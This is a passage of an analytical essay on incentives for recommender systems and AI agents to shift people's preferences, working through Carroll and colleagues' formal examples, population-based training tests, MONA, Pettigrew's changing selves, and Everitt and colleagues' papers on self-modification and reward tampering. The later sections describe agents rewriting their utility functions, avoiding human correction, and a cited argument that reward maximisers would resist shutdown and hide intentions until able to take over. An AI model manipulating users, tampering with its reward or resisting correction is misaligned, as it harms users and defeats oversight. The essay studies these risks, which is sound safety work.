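The clickbait shown in the last session is not influence under the paper's definition, which compares the preference states $\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1}$ under a policy with those under inaction. The last action is taken in $\theta_{H-1}$ and changes $\theta_H$, which the definition leaves out. A reader who sees news until the final session is therefore normal at every step the definition compares.

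With a horizon of one, the list contains only $\theta_0$, which no action can affect, so no policy counts as influencing anyone. Yet Carroll and colleagues use clickbait to show that influence can be optimal at H = 1. With the scores above, there is no influence incentive under their definition at any fixed horizon, because the best plan always leaves the clickbait until the last step.

Adding the final preference state fixes this:

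$$\mathbb{P}(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_H \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_H \mid \pi_{\mathrm{noop}})$$

The paper's trajectories already include $\theta_H$, so the change requires no new formalism. The clickbait example now has an influence incentive at every fixed horizon, including H = 1. Everything that counted as influence before still counts, since two policies that differ over the shorter list also differ over the longer one. The theorem about permanent shifts therefore still holds, and its explicit horizon becomes slightly shorter because the proof no longer has to allow for an influence action on the last step. For the ballet service, the guarantee starts at 21 sessions instead of 23.

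The longer list still misses changes that take time to appear. An article might persuade a reader to join a forum that changes their views a month later. At the end of the episode, only the world state has changed. One could catch such cases by following the person for a fixed number of further steps, with the system inactive, and comparing the preference states over the whole period, but someone would have to decide how long that period should be.

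### Looking ahead without reaching the end

The last-step effect depends on H being the length of an episode rather than a planning depth. A recommender with a planning depth of two that replans at every session will plan to show news now and clickbait next time. At the next session it makes the same plan, so it never shows the clickbait, much as the ballet service kept postponing its introductions.

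Carroll and colleagues isolate the difference in a small example with two actions, stay and go. Staying returns the system to the starting state and earns a reward of 1 per step. Going earns a larger reward once, say 2, and nothing afterwards. Over 100 steps, the three kinds of system behave as follows.

| System | What it does | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Episode of 100 steps | Stays 99 times, then goes | 101 |
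| Replans, depth 1 | Goes at once | 2 |
| Replans, depth 2 or more | Always stays | 100 |

However large the reward for going, the system that looks two steps ahead keeps postponing it. If going earned 1,000, the best two-step plan would still be to stay and then go, for a total of 1,001. This is useful when the postponed action is clickbait, but the system would also put off something the person badly needed.

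### One step at a time, over and over

A system that chooses one item at a time can also end up with a long-horizon policy if the score it uses to rank items takes later events into account. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube's recommender in 2016 chose videos by their effect on session watch time. This depends on what the user watches after the recommended video, and therefore on what the system recommends next.

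The paper reduces this kind of recommender to a loop. Let $\hat Q(s,a)$ be the predicted long-term metric, such as session watch time, if the system recommends item a to a user in context s. The loop is:

1. Start with some predictor $\hat Q_0$.
2. For each user, recommend the item with the highest predicted value.
3. Record what users do under this rule.
4. Train the predictor further on the new records, then return to step 2.

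No step in the loop searches over sequences of recommendations. But the records come from the rule in use, so an accurate predictor learns the expected total from recommending a now and following that rule afterwards. In reinforcement learning, this quantity is the rule's action value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, and estimating it is policy evaluation. Choosing the item with the highest value is policy improvement. The new rule π′ satisfies

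$$Q^\pi(s, \pi'(s)) \geq Q^\pi(s, \pi(s))$$

in every context, so using it for one step and then going back to the old rule can't lower the expected total. The same is true of using it for a second step, a third and so on, so the new rule is at least as good as the old one throughout. Repeating the two steps is policy iteration, a standard method for finding an optimal policy. In a finite model with exact values, it stops only when no single change of action can help, and the rule is then optimal over the whole period that the metric covers.

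The opening example of the jazz listener shows how quickly this can lead to influence. Suppose the metric is the total score over three sessions, and the service begins by playing familiar songs to everyone. The table gives the values an accurate predictor would learn for an indifferent listener's first session.

| Rule in use | Start with familiar songs | Start with jazz |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar songs for everyone | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 |
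| Jazz for fond listeners only | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | 1 + 6 + 6 = 13 |

In the first round of retraining, jazz looks like a mistake for indifferent listeners, because the service would follow it with familiar songs, which fond listeners score at 2. But the records show that fond listeners prefer jazz, so the service starts playing it to them. Becoming fond now leads to higher scores, so in the second round the predictor ranks jazz first for indifferent listeners too, which produces the plan that changes their taste.

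The example assumes that the data include some jazz played to both kinds of listener. The published loop always recommends the top-ranked item, so it could settle on familiar songs and never collect this data. The predictor also has to recognise from the context when a listener is fond of jazz.

Carroll and colleagues add that long-term values are hard to estimate, that users and content change while the system is learning, and that real recommenders filter and reorder their lists for variety. Nobody had measured how much these factors weaken the effect. They had not seen the equivalence in print, but they say some practitioners knew of it. They advise treating the longest period covered by any of a recommender's metrics as its effective horizon. A system that ranks by session watch time would have a horizon of one session, while one that ranks by whether users come back next month would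 have a much longer horizon.

Some services deliberately optimize for longer-term outcomes. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) designed a podcast recommender for Spotify around outcomes over several weeks or months, and reported large gains over conventional methods in A/B tests. A long-term gain doesn't show whether the system found better podcasts for listeners' existing tastes or changed those tastes, because either could produce the same result in the metric.

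### Short-sighted learners that sacrificed reward

A training procedure can favour actions that increase later rewards, even when the reward covers only the present step. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this in environments simple enough that any incentive the learner could detect would affect its behaviour. They call an incentive "hidden" if the learner acts as though it weren't there, and "revealed" if training leads the learner to follow it.

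One test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperating is the better strategy for any discount factor above 0.5, but the researchers set γ = 0, so a truly short-sighted agent should defect. Cooperating counts as failing the test because it represents giving up reward now to improve one's future circumstances, as Bob's system does.

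The other test asks a learner to predict two random numbers, each with a mean of zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 instead of 0 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now, but lowers the total over both steps if the other number's variance is larger than that.

Ordinary learners passed both tests. Many failed once the researchers added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. Larger populations and more frequent replacement led to more failures. In the dilemma, selection used only the reward on the last step before each replacement, but agents that had cooperated just before that step had an advantage on it. Selection therefore favored earlier sacrifices that the agents' own learning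 rule ignored.

Failures occurred even when replacement followed every step, so a longer time scale can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that an agent now inclined to cooperate had probably cooperated the step before, so cooperative agents tended to collect the extra point. A similar problem arose in Q-learning, which has no population. With γ = 0, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. It could not see its previous move, and because it tended to repeat itself, it mostly experienced cooperation after cooperation, which earned 0, and defection after defection, which earned −0.5. This made cooperation look better for the current step than it was.

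To fix this, the researchers rotated the learners through copies of the environment, so that each learner's sacrifice benefited the next. This cut failures in both tests to near the level of ordinary learners, although cooperation still reached 20 per cent in one setting with ten learners and replacement at every step.

The same remedy did not work in their simulated news service. Showing users a type of article increased their interest in it, and the more they liked what they saw, the more often they came back. The researchers scored the recommender on how accurately it predicted clicks. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The audience usually narrowed to a single type of user, and this happened sooner with population-based training. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent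 accurate; below that, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training.

Krueger and colleagues made these users able to change, so the simulation can't show how easily real readers change. But the prisoner's dilemma test shows that setting γ to zero doesn't guarantee a system is short-sighted. One also has to know how its developers choose between versions and over what period they measure success.

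### Foresight from an overseer, and ratings at every turn

If short-sighted optimisation leads to clickbait, one option is to keep it short-sighted but make the reward reflect each action's expected later effects. *MONA* (2025) proposes this as a way to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system takes several steps to get a high score by means its designers did not intend. The agent maximises only the reward for its next action, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of where the action will lead.

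For the clickbait reader whose trust returns after one session of news, an overseer who foresees the full loss of 4 points would lower clickbait's score from 8 to 4, below the 5 for news. An overseer who foresees only half the loss would lower it to 6, and clickbait would still score higher. The method therefore needs an overseer with reasonably good foresight.

The approval also has to come from a forecast rather than observed results, because real-world feedback would bring back the reward hacking. Session watch time is this kind of feedback, so the retraining loop ends up with a long horizon, while *MONA* is meant to keep a short one. The method also doesn't restrict what happens within a single step. *MONA* treats a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response it could react to, so one long persuasive message can be a single step. The paper acknowledges that very long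 or consequential steps are very hard to evaluate.

Researchers are also starting to train chat assistants over longer horizons, partly because assistants lose track of what users want during a conversation. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains simulated users that privately react to the assistant and rate it numerically at every turn, and uses these evaluations to train assistants over whole conversations. It cites an analysis in which users pushed back against assistants' output 44 per cent of the time.

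Summing turn-by-turn ratings is close to real-time reward. An assistant could raise the total by giving better answers or by making the user easier to please early in the conversation. Training can reward the second strategy only if the simulated users' standards can shift in response to what the assistant says. Even if they can't, the assistant may still learn flattery that affects real users.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that its developers repeatedly retrained for social engagement, which grew strongly over nine months. The remaining challenges they list include better optimisation over many turns and principled ways to detect reward hacking. Better optimisation over many turns would lengthen the horizon within a conversation. Repeated release and retraining may already extend it across conversations, if the developers keep the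 versions that bring people back.

### Between clickbait and habit

According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube successfully tested longer horizons as a way to reduce clickbait. But in the recommender they sketch, a longer horizon makes it worthwhile to encourage addiction instead.

An extension of the clickbait example shows how far apart the two may be. Suppose the service can also show a serial that a normal reader scores at 2. After enough episodes in a row, the reader forms a permanent habit and scores the serial at 7 and everything else at 0. A disillusioned reader scores the serial at 0 and is not changed by it. Compared with showing news, the service loses 3 points per session while the habit forms and gains 2 per session afterwards. By the earlier rule for shifts that take k steps, forming the habit beats showing news when $\gamma^k > 3/5$.

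| Disillusionment | Sessions to form the habit | Clickbait beats news | Habit beats news | News is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 3 | γ below 0.43 | γ above 0.84 | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Permanent | 1 | γ below 0.43 | γ above 0.60 | 0.43 to 0.60 |
| Ends after one session of news | 3 | γ below 0.75 | γ above 0.84 | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| Ends after one session of news | 1 | γ below 0.75 | γ above 0.60 | never |

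In the last row, at least one kind of influence is more rewarding than plain news at every discount factor, and both are when the discount factor is between 0.60 and 0.75. At γ = 0.7, for example, plain news is worth 16.7, alternating clickbait with news is worth 17.1, and forming the habit is worth 18.3.

A designer could choose a safe discount factor in the other three rows, but would need to know how long readers stay disillusioned and how quickly they form habits. Both probably differ between readers, so a value that is safe for one may not be safe for another. Carroll and colleagues leave open the empirical question of whether real recommenders trained over long horizons discover harmful strategies of this kind.

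## When every version of the person objects to the shift

Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he wants the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which the person does not want the influence either before or after it happens, but real-time reward still makes influencing them optimal. As in Bob's case, the world has one state. Influencing the person puts them in a shifted preference state by the next step, and doing nothing returns them to the original one.

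| Preference state | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 |
| Shifted | 25 | 20 |

In both the original and the shifted state, the person rates doing nothing 5 points above influence at each step. Doing nothing throughout is therefore the best policy according to both states, and the case isn't normatively ambiguous. Over ten steps, the original state gives doing nothing 50 points and gives 5 to a plan that influences the person until the last step and then stops. The shifted state gives them 250 and 205, so the difference is 45 points in both cases.

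Under real-time reward, the plan earns 0 at the first step, 20 at each of the next eight and 25 at the last. The total is 185, compared with 50 for doing nothing.

Splitting each score into two parts shows where the extra points come from. The action contributes 5 if the system does nothing and 0 if it influences the person, whatever state they are in. The shifted state adds 20 at every step that begins in it. Each act of influence therefore gives up 5 points now and adds 20 to the next step, which is worthwhile at every step but the last, since no step follows it. In an endless interaction, influence is worthwhile when 20γ > 5, that is, when γ > 0.25. The one-step threshold rule gives the same answer with c = 5 and g = 15.

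### Moving the zero point

Suppose we add a constant b to every score that the person gives in one preference state θ. If that state judges all H steps, the total for every policy rises by bH and the ranking stays the same. Real-time reward counts the constant only at the steps that the person begins in θ:

$$U'_{\mathrm{RT}}(\pi) = U_{\mathrm{RT}}(\pi) + b\,N_\theta(\pi)$$

where $U_{\mathrm{RT}}(\pi)$ is the expected total under policy π and $N_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected number of such steps. Policies differ in how long they keep the person in θ, so a positive constant acts as a payment for keeping them there and a negative one as a charge. Only adding the same constant in every state makes no difference.

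In the next table, the shifted state always prefers doing nothing by 5 points. Only its zero point changes.

| Added to the shifted state's scores | Its scores: do nothing, influence | Influence until the last of ten steps | Do nothing for ten steps | Influence pays for γ above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +30 | 55, 50 | 455 | 50 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 25, 20 | 185 | 50 | 0.25 |
| −10 | 15, 10 | 95 | 50 | 0.50 |
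| −15 | 10, 5 | 50 | 50 | never |
| −20 | 5, 0 | 5 | 50 | never |

Subtracting 20 makes the two states' scores identical and removes the incentive. Subtracting 15 is already enough, because the two plans then tie.

Adding a constant to one version's scores can also create an incentive to influence the person. In an earlier variant of Bob's case, natural Bob gave 10 to being left alone and −5 to the content, while influenced Bob gave them 5 and 0. Doing nothing was optimal at every discount factor γ. If we add 20 to both of influenced Bob's scores, influence becomes optimal for horizons of three or more steps, or for γ above 0.6.

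For a shift that takes one step, the cost c is the difference between two scores from the same state, so moving that state's zero point doesn't affect it. The gain g is a score in the new state minus a score in the old one, so moving either zero point alone changes g by the same amount. The theorem about permanent shifts also compares scores across states. If we subtract 3 from every score the ballet lover gives, the long-run averages before and after the shift become equal and the theorem's condition fails, although the viewer's taste in programmes hasn't changed. The thresholds for slow, fading and reversible shifts depend on the zero points too. Clickbait at a horizon of one is an exception, because the 8 for clickbait and the 5 for news come from the same reader in the same state. But whether a longer horizon removes the clickbait does depend on comparing two states.

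A system trained on the original numbers will still get more reward by influencing the person, whatever those numbers mean. But if the zero points are arbitrary, this incentive reflects how somebody set up the scoring rather than what the person wants.

### The case for making the shift

A defender of real-time reward can accept the example and say that the system is right. Suppose the shifted state is a better mood, and each step spent in it is worth 20 points more to the person. Influence is then like an unpleasant treatment that loses the person 5 points today and gains them 20 tomorrow. Refusing it because of the initial loss would ignore its main effect.

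Carroll and colleagues concede that the example could be a reason to doubt whether agreement between a person's preference states is enough to decide what a system should do, but they side with the person's autonomy. They think the scores should already reflect any comparison between states that the person wants to make. This is possible in the example because the action determines the next preference state, so someone scoring the influence can take into account how it will change them. They still mark it down in both states.

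I think the disagreement turns partly on what a score records.

If the reward records how a step feels, the original state's 5 and 0 mean only that influence is less pleasant at the time, and the person hasn't objected to the shift as a whole in either state. If it records a considered judgement, the person has objected in both states, and the extra 20 points reflect either something they have already weighed or a difference in how they use numbers in each state. The paper informally defines a reward function in terms of learning how the person would evaluate each step, which is closer to the second reading.

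The defence also requires that scores can be added up over time, which is the other disputed assumption behind real-time reward. As Carroll and colleagues recount, James Griffin criticised this "totting-up" model, in which well-being over a period is the sum of well-being at each moment. Derek Parfit, in work he expanded in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), doubted that anyone could in practice evaluate a life timelessly, because people make every evaluation at a particular time. By contrast, the economist John Harsanyi used a notion of welfare in 1953 that assumes a person's judgements before and after a change of preferences are comparable.

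### What choices reveal about the scale

Even a defender who accepts both assumptions needs numbers that are accurate enough to compare. Carroll and colleagues doubt that reward learning can supply them, and the most commonly used model of human choice shows one reason. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person chooses A over B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

The person chooses doing nothing over influence 99.3 per cent of the time whether the scores are 5 and 0 or 25 and 20, because only the difference between the scores affects the choice. Choices between these actions in each state therefore give a learner no evidence of the 20 points added to both scores, which create the incentive.

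The model does have a fixed unit, but that unit is based on how consistently the person chooses. If someone picks one option over another 73 per cent of the time, the options' scores differ by 1. If they pick it 88 per cent of the time, the scores differ by 2. A person who chose more consistently after a shift would therefore appear to care more.

Numerical ratings can't establish whether something is worth as much to a person after a shift as before it, since a person in a better mood may simply give higher ratings. Clicks have a fixed zero and unit, but they leave the same question open, because a click may not be worth the same to the person after the shift.

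### Putting two selves on one scale

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) examines how a person might compare the values they hold at different times. He measures the strength of a desire by the risks someone will take to satisfy it. He assigns the worst outcome any number a and the best any larger number b. If the person is indifferent between an outcome and a gamble with probability p of the best and 1 − p of the worst, that outcome has a utility of (1 − p)a + pb. Because a and b are arbitrary, multiplying all the utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them describes the same person equally well. Combining the utilities of two selves without a common scale would therefore be like averaging Celsius temperatures from one hemisphere with Fahrenheit temperatures from the other.

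Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who is choosing between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She now rates the police job 3 and the conservation job 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will rate the police job 10 and the conservation job 1. If she joins the conservation service, her values will stay the same. Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of how her present and later selves rate the life she actually leads. With weight α on her present self and 1 − α on her later one, the police job scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and the conservation job scores 5, so she should join the police if α is below 5/7.

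The zero point matters here too. If we subtract 5 from both of the future officer's utilities, she gives the police job 5 and the other job −4. She still prefers the police job by 9 points, but its average utility is now 3α + 5(1 − α), which never exceeds 5.

Pettigrew considers several ways of finding a common scale and rejects them. One is Harsanyi's suggestion to imagine being in each person's position and rank the combinations of person and outcome. But someone who has never had a child may be unable to imagine accurately how they would value things as a parent, and a comparison is most needed for large changes like this.

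Another method, the zero-one rule, scores every self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. Pettigrew objects that a man who keeps imagining worse tortures would raise the utility of his lemon ice cream, because the bottom of his scale keeps moving down. When applied to the scores for single steps, the rule removes the incentive to influence Bob, since natural Bob already gives 1 to being left alone. But it also scores ordinary news for a disillusioned reader at 1, the same as clickbait for a normal reader. Showing clickbait at once and news thereafter then earns the maximum at every horizon, because the reader's disappointment no longer lowers the scores.

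A third method looks for outcomes that a person values equally before and after the change. As a police officer, Aneri might report that chocolate ice cream means as much to her as it ever did. But the utility of eating it is an average over the lives in which she might do so. That average has risen, because she now knows she is living an officer's life, which she has come to value more. However, the difference in utility between two lives may have stayed the same if they differ only in whether she eats chocolate or vanilla. If both selves agree on this difference, it gives their scales a common unit but not a common zero.

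The unanimous case has this gap. If we assume that the 5-point difference between doing nothing and influencing the person means the same in both states, the two scales share a unit, but the 20 points remain undetermined.

### When the zero point drops out

A common unit is enough if the same selves judge every option. Pettigrew shows that adding a constant to one self's utilities then raises every option's weighted average by the same amount, so it can't change which option is best. But a common unit isn't enough when different options bring different selves into existence, as Aneri's options do.

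In Bob's case, this means that natural Bob and influenced Bob both judge every step, whichever state he is actually in. With weight w on natural Bob, doing nothing is better when 110w > 200(1 − w), or w above about 0.65. Adding a constant to influenced Bob's scores doesn't change that threshold, but dividing them by ten lowers it to about 0.15. In the unanimous case, where both versions of Bob object to the shift, doing nothing is best at any weights. Real-time reward doesn't guarantee this, because the policy determines how many steps Bob judges in each state.

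Aneri's kind of average can also overrule a unanimous objection. Suppose the ten-step example has a present self in the original state and a later self that is in the shifted state only if the system influences the person. Doing nothing gets 50 from each self. Influencing the person until the last step gets 5 from the present self and 205 from the later one. With weight α on the present self, the average is 5α + 205(1 − α), which is above 50 whenever α is below 0.775. The average then favors influence even though the shifted self would have given 250 to doing nothing.

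Pettigrew believes that selves can be put on a common scale by matching intervals between outcomes, a method closely related to the ones he rejects. That would still leave the weights open. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, points out that the rational part of Pettigrew's theory requires only that the weights sum to one, so it permits an α above or below 0.775. Carroll and colleagues add that a person who reassesses the weights at every decision may end up with inconsistent plans. They also ask whether the weights can be separated from the scores, since Bob's present scores may already include how much he wants his possible future as a happy conspiracy theorist to count. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, raise the related question of which self has normative authority when a person is modelled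 as several selves, as is conventional in their field.

### Letting each self adjust its scores

If neither learning nor philosophy fixes the scale, each self might choose scores that express how much the outcome matters to it. For Bob, this leads to the endless strategic voting described earlier, in which influenced Bob has the advantage. Over 100 steps, each extra point from influenced Bob counts 99 times, so natural Bob has to lower his score for the content by 99 points to cancel it.

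Capping scores between −100 and 100 would end the contest. Natural Bob would give 100 to being left alone and −100 to the content, and influenced Bob would do the reverse, so doing nothing would win at every horizon. But pushing every score to its limit reproduces the zero-one rule on a different scale, and the cap would determine the result rather than the strength of either preference.

In the unanimous case, both selves want the system to do nothing. The shifted self could remove the system's incentive to influence the person by lowering all its scores by 15 points. The unwanted influence occurs only because the shifted self reports high scores without considering how the system will use them.

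### A rule that needs no common scale

Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if, under every reachable preference state, its expected total reward is at least as high as that of doing nothing. Their proposed objective is to pick a Pareto-efficient policy from this set, meaning that no other policy is better under one state and at least as good under all the rest. Both tests compare totals only within a single preference state, so changing that state's zero point or unit doesn't affect them.

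When every version of the person objects to the shift, this rule selects doing nothing, but it can still allow influence in other cases. In the paper's example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The stuck self, the future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is best, but all rate staying stuck as the worst. The system may therefore encourage either career, and the rule doesn't choose between them.

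The drawback is that the rule blocks a policy if the person would object to it in any preference state they could reach, however unlikely they are to reach it. The rule protects Bob from the conspiracy theories, but it also stops Diana's trainer from nudging her, because Diana objects when she is tired.

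## An agent that can rewrite its own goals

An AI that can edit its own program has far more goals to choose from than a system that changes a person's preferences, which is limited to preferences that person could come to have. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when such an AI would change its own goals. One of the agents defined in the paper adds up scores much as real-time reward does, and it always has an optimal plan in which it rewrites its goals.

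### Installing a perfect score

Their example is an AI that plays chess by typing its moves and receives a reward between 0 and 1 each turn. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function, the rule that scores what happens, with one that always returns 1. After that, it gets the maximum score every turn, however badly it plays.

In the formal model, the agent makes two choices at each step t: an action in the world, and the utility function $u_{t+1}$ that it will hold next. The world responds with an observation. Write $h_t$ for the history up to and including that observation. A utility function gives each history a number from 0 to 1, which depends on what happened in the world but not on which functions the agent installed. A "hedonistic" agent chooses the policy π that maximises

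$$V^{\pi}(h_{t-1}) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1}(h_t) + \gamma V^{\pi}(h_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\right]$$

The score for each step comes from the function that the agent has just installed.

Let $u^*$ be the function that gives 1 to every history, and let $\pi^*$ be any policy that takes the same world action and installs $u^*$ at every step. The theorem is that $V^{\pi}(h) \leq V^{\pi^*}(h)$ for every policy $\pi$ and every history $h$.

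Under $\pi^*$ the utility is 1 at every step, so the discounted total is 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). No utility function ever gives more than 1, so no policy can have a higher total.

The paper assumes that γ lies strictly between 0 and 1, which keeps the total finite, but its exact value makes no difference. Over a fixed horizon of H steps, $\pi^*$ would earn H, which is again the maximum. Scores must have an upper limit, because otherwise the agent could always install a function that gave even higher scores.

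The theorem also needs $u^*$ to be among the functions the agent can install, since the proof fails without it. The model lets the agent make any available modification at any step, which the paper acknowledges is an overestimate of what real agents could do. If the original function were the only one available, the agent would be an ordinary one that can't change its goals.

The theorem shows only that installing $u^*$ is optimal. There is an incentive, in the sense used for people, only if every optimal policy changes the function. That is nearly always true here, because the agent gives every possible observation some probability. Keeping the original function is therefore optimal only if some way of acting would score 1 at every step whatever the agent observed. A chess-playing agent that might lose a game, for example, can't guarantee that score.

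Any world action is good enough for $\pi^*$, so an optimal hedonistic agent can do arbitrarily badly at its original task. Everitt and colleagues warn that in the worst case it would care only about surviving to keep receiving its scores, though it might also not mind being shut down. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that we should expect the worse outcome, because an agent that maximises reward over all future time has a reason to stop people from switching it off or undoing the change, and to hide its intentions until it has a workable plan for taking over. If people can restore the old function, the agent gains by making the new one permanent. The 2016 model leaves this out because it assumes that only the agent can change its function.

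### Why people are harder to change

The difference is partly in timing. Real-time reward scores a step by the preferences the person has when the step begins, whereas the hedonistic agent uses the function it has when the step ends. If Bob's steps were scored by his preferences at the end of each step, influencing him would be optimal even at a horizon of one, as it is under final reward.

Yet the hedonistic agent would lose nothing even if its old function scored the step in which it made the change, because it could take whichever action that function scored highest and install $u^*$ in the same step. The shift cost c would be zero. Bob's system can't choose its action separately from whether to change him, because the only action that changes him is the one he scores at −100.

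In the chess example, typing the command does use up a turn. Suppose the agent normally earns m per turn, and the old function gives the wasted turn 0. Then c = m and g = 1 − m, and the one-step rule gives

$$\gamma > m \qquad \text{or, without discounting,} \qquad H > \frac{1}{1-m}$$

An agent that earns 0.5 per turn would rewrite its goals if its discount factor is above 0.5, or if it acts over three or more turns. An agent that earns 0.99 per turn has so little left to gain that it would do so only if its discount factor is above 0.99, or if it acts over more than 100 turns.

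A person's reachable preferences are also much more limited. Neither Bob nor the ballet lover can be changed into someone who gives everything a top score, so the system still has to supply what the changed person wants. This is why the theorem about permanent shifts has to compare long-run averages.

### Scoring the future by present goals

The hedonistic agent's incentive depends on each new function scoring the steps that follow. Everitt and colleagues define two other agents that score all future steps by the function they hold now, replacing $u_{k+1}$ in the sum with $u_t$. The "ignorant" agent predicts that it will continue with its current policy whatever function it installs. The "realistic" agent takes into account that a new function will change what it does.

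| Agent | Function that scores future steps | Incentive to change its goals | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will hold then | For | Caring only about survival |
| Ignorant | The one it holds now | None either way | Damaging itself by accident |
| Realistic | The one it holds now | Against | Resisting correction |

The ignorant agent assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in what it installs, so it might break its own program without expecting any loss.

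The realistic chess agent would not type the command, because a successor with a perfect score for every move would have no reason to win, and the agent's present function counts lost games as a loss. The paper proves that if the agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts also chooses actions that are optimal according to the original function. Suppose the agent adopted a policy that would act badly after some observation it considers possible. The change would lower its expected total, so an optimal agent would not make it. Repeating this argument at each step proves the theorem, which covers only the histories that the agent's own actions can lead to.

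*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also showed that an agent would not modify its utility function, but it assumed that the agent would make a modification only if doing so was strictly better. The 2016 theorem drops this assumption, so it also covers cases where two choices are equally good. Neither result rules out the chess agent hacking the program that reports its wins, because the hack changes the agent's observations and leaves its utility function unchanged.

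The realistic agent protects its goals, which is a problem when those goals are wrong. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change its reward function by stepping on certain squares.

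An agent that maximises the reward it will receive changes its reward function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. A realistic agent avoids the user and the squares that change the function, and collects rocks. The paper also describes an agent that plans as though its present function will control all its future actions, although later functions will take over. This agent has no reason to avoid correction or to tamper, so it passes the user and ends up collecting diamonds.

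These results assume, among other things, that the reward function doesn't directly affect the state of the world, and that its scores depend only on that state, not on which reward function the agent has at the time. The result for the agent that protects its goals also assumes that the function provides no information about how the world will change. The first assumption is much less plausible when the function being changed is a person's, because what people want affects what they do.

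### The part of the gain that disappears

Applied to a person, the same remedy gives the initial reward objective, in which the preferences the person starts with score every step. Its effect on the break-even rule, H > 1 + c/g, is easiest to see by splitting the shift gain g into two parts. Let x be what happens in a step if the system leaves the person alone, and y what happens in a step after the shift. Then

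$$g = \big[R_{\text{new}}(y) - R_{\text{old}}(y)\big] + \big[R_{\text{old}}(y) - R_{\text{old}}(x)\big]$$

The first bracket is the change in score from using the new preferences instead of the old ones to evaluate the same events. The second is the change in score from different events, evaluated using the old preferences.

| Case | g | From new preferences | From different events |
|---|---|---|---|
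| Jazz listener | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Bob | 90 | 200 | −110 |
| Person who objects before and after | 15 | 20 | −5 |

Scoring everything by the initial preferences removes the first bracket. The shift cost c stays the same, because both of its scores already come from the old preferences. The incentive to influence these three people then disappears at every horizon and discount factor. For Bob, each further showing of the content loses another 110 points instead of gaining 90. This also avoids comparing scores between selves, since only the initial self's scores count.

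But the second bracket can be positive. If changing a person causes events that their old preferences favour, the system can have an incentive to change that person even though the new preferences never affect its reward.

### The writer's curse

Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike being one.

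Once he is a poet, Derek scores each step at −10. For the rest of the calculation, I assume that ambitious Derek scores a step at 10 if he is a poet and 0 if he is anything else, and that each score depends on what he is when the step begins. The totals over ten steps are as follows.

| Plan | Scored by initial ambition | Real-time reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave Derek alone | 0 | 0 |
| Encourage him at every step | 90 | −90 |

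The first step scores 0 either way, because he is not yet a poet. Judged by his initial ambition, each of the other nine steps is worth 10 if he is a poet, so the best plan makes him a poet and keeps him one. Under real-time reward, those nine steps are worth −10 each, so the best plan leaves him alone. In the split above, g is −10 because his new preferences contribute −20 and being a poet contributes 10. Scoring by his initial ambition removes the −20, which creates the incentive to make him a poet.

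The initial reward objective doesn't limit how unhappy Derek may become. If he scored life as a poet at −1,000, encouraging him throughout would still earn 90.

Someone could defend the encouragement because Derek's ambition already allowed for unhappiness, and people often admire artists who accept that. Carroll and colleagues still rate the plan as undesirable, though they accept that readers may disagree. They object to keeping a person constantly dissatisfied for the sake of a goal he no longer has. The defence is stronger for helping Derek start than for pressing him to continue after he wants to stop, but the initial reward objective favours both.

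Derek's change of preferences is a side effect. His dislike of poetry doesn't help make him a poet, and the assistant would get the same reward if he still loved it. Carroll and colleagues say that using initial reward removes "direct" incentives to influence people but leaves side effects like this one.

Their second example suggests that direct incentives can also remain. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for, so he drinks one and scores each day at −1. By making him anxious about dehydration, the AI can get him to aim for three, so that he drinks two. By his initial preferences, this is worth 0, an improvement of 1 per day. By his new preferences, it is worth −5, because he is anxious and still misses his target. The AI needs to change his preference because the new one makes him drink more. The kitchen robot that keeps someone away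 from onions also has a direct incentive, which is to stop them from coming to prefer delivering onions. In both cases a preference affects the world, which the assumption in the reward-tampering paper rules out.

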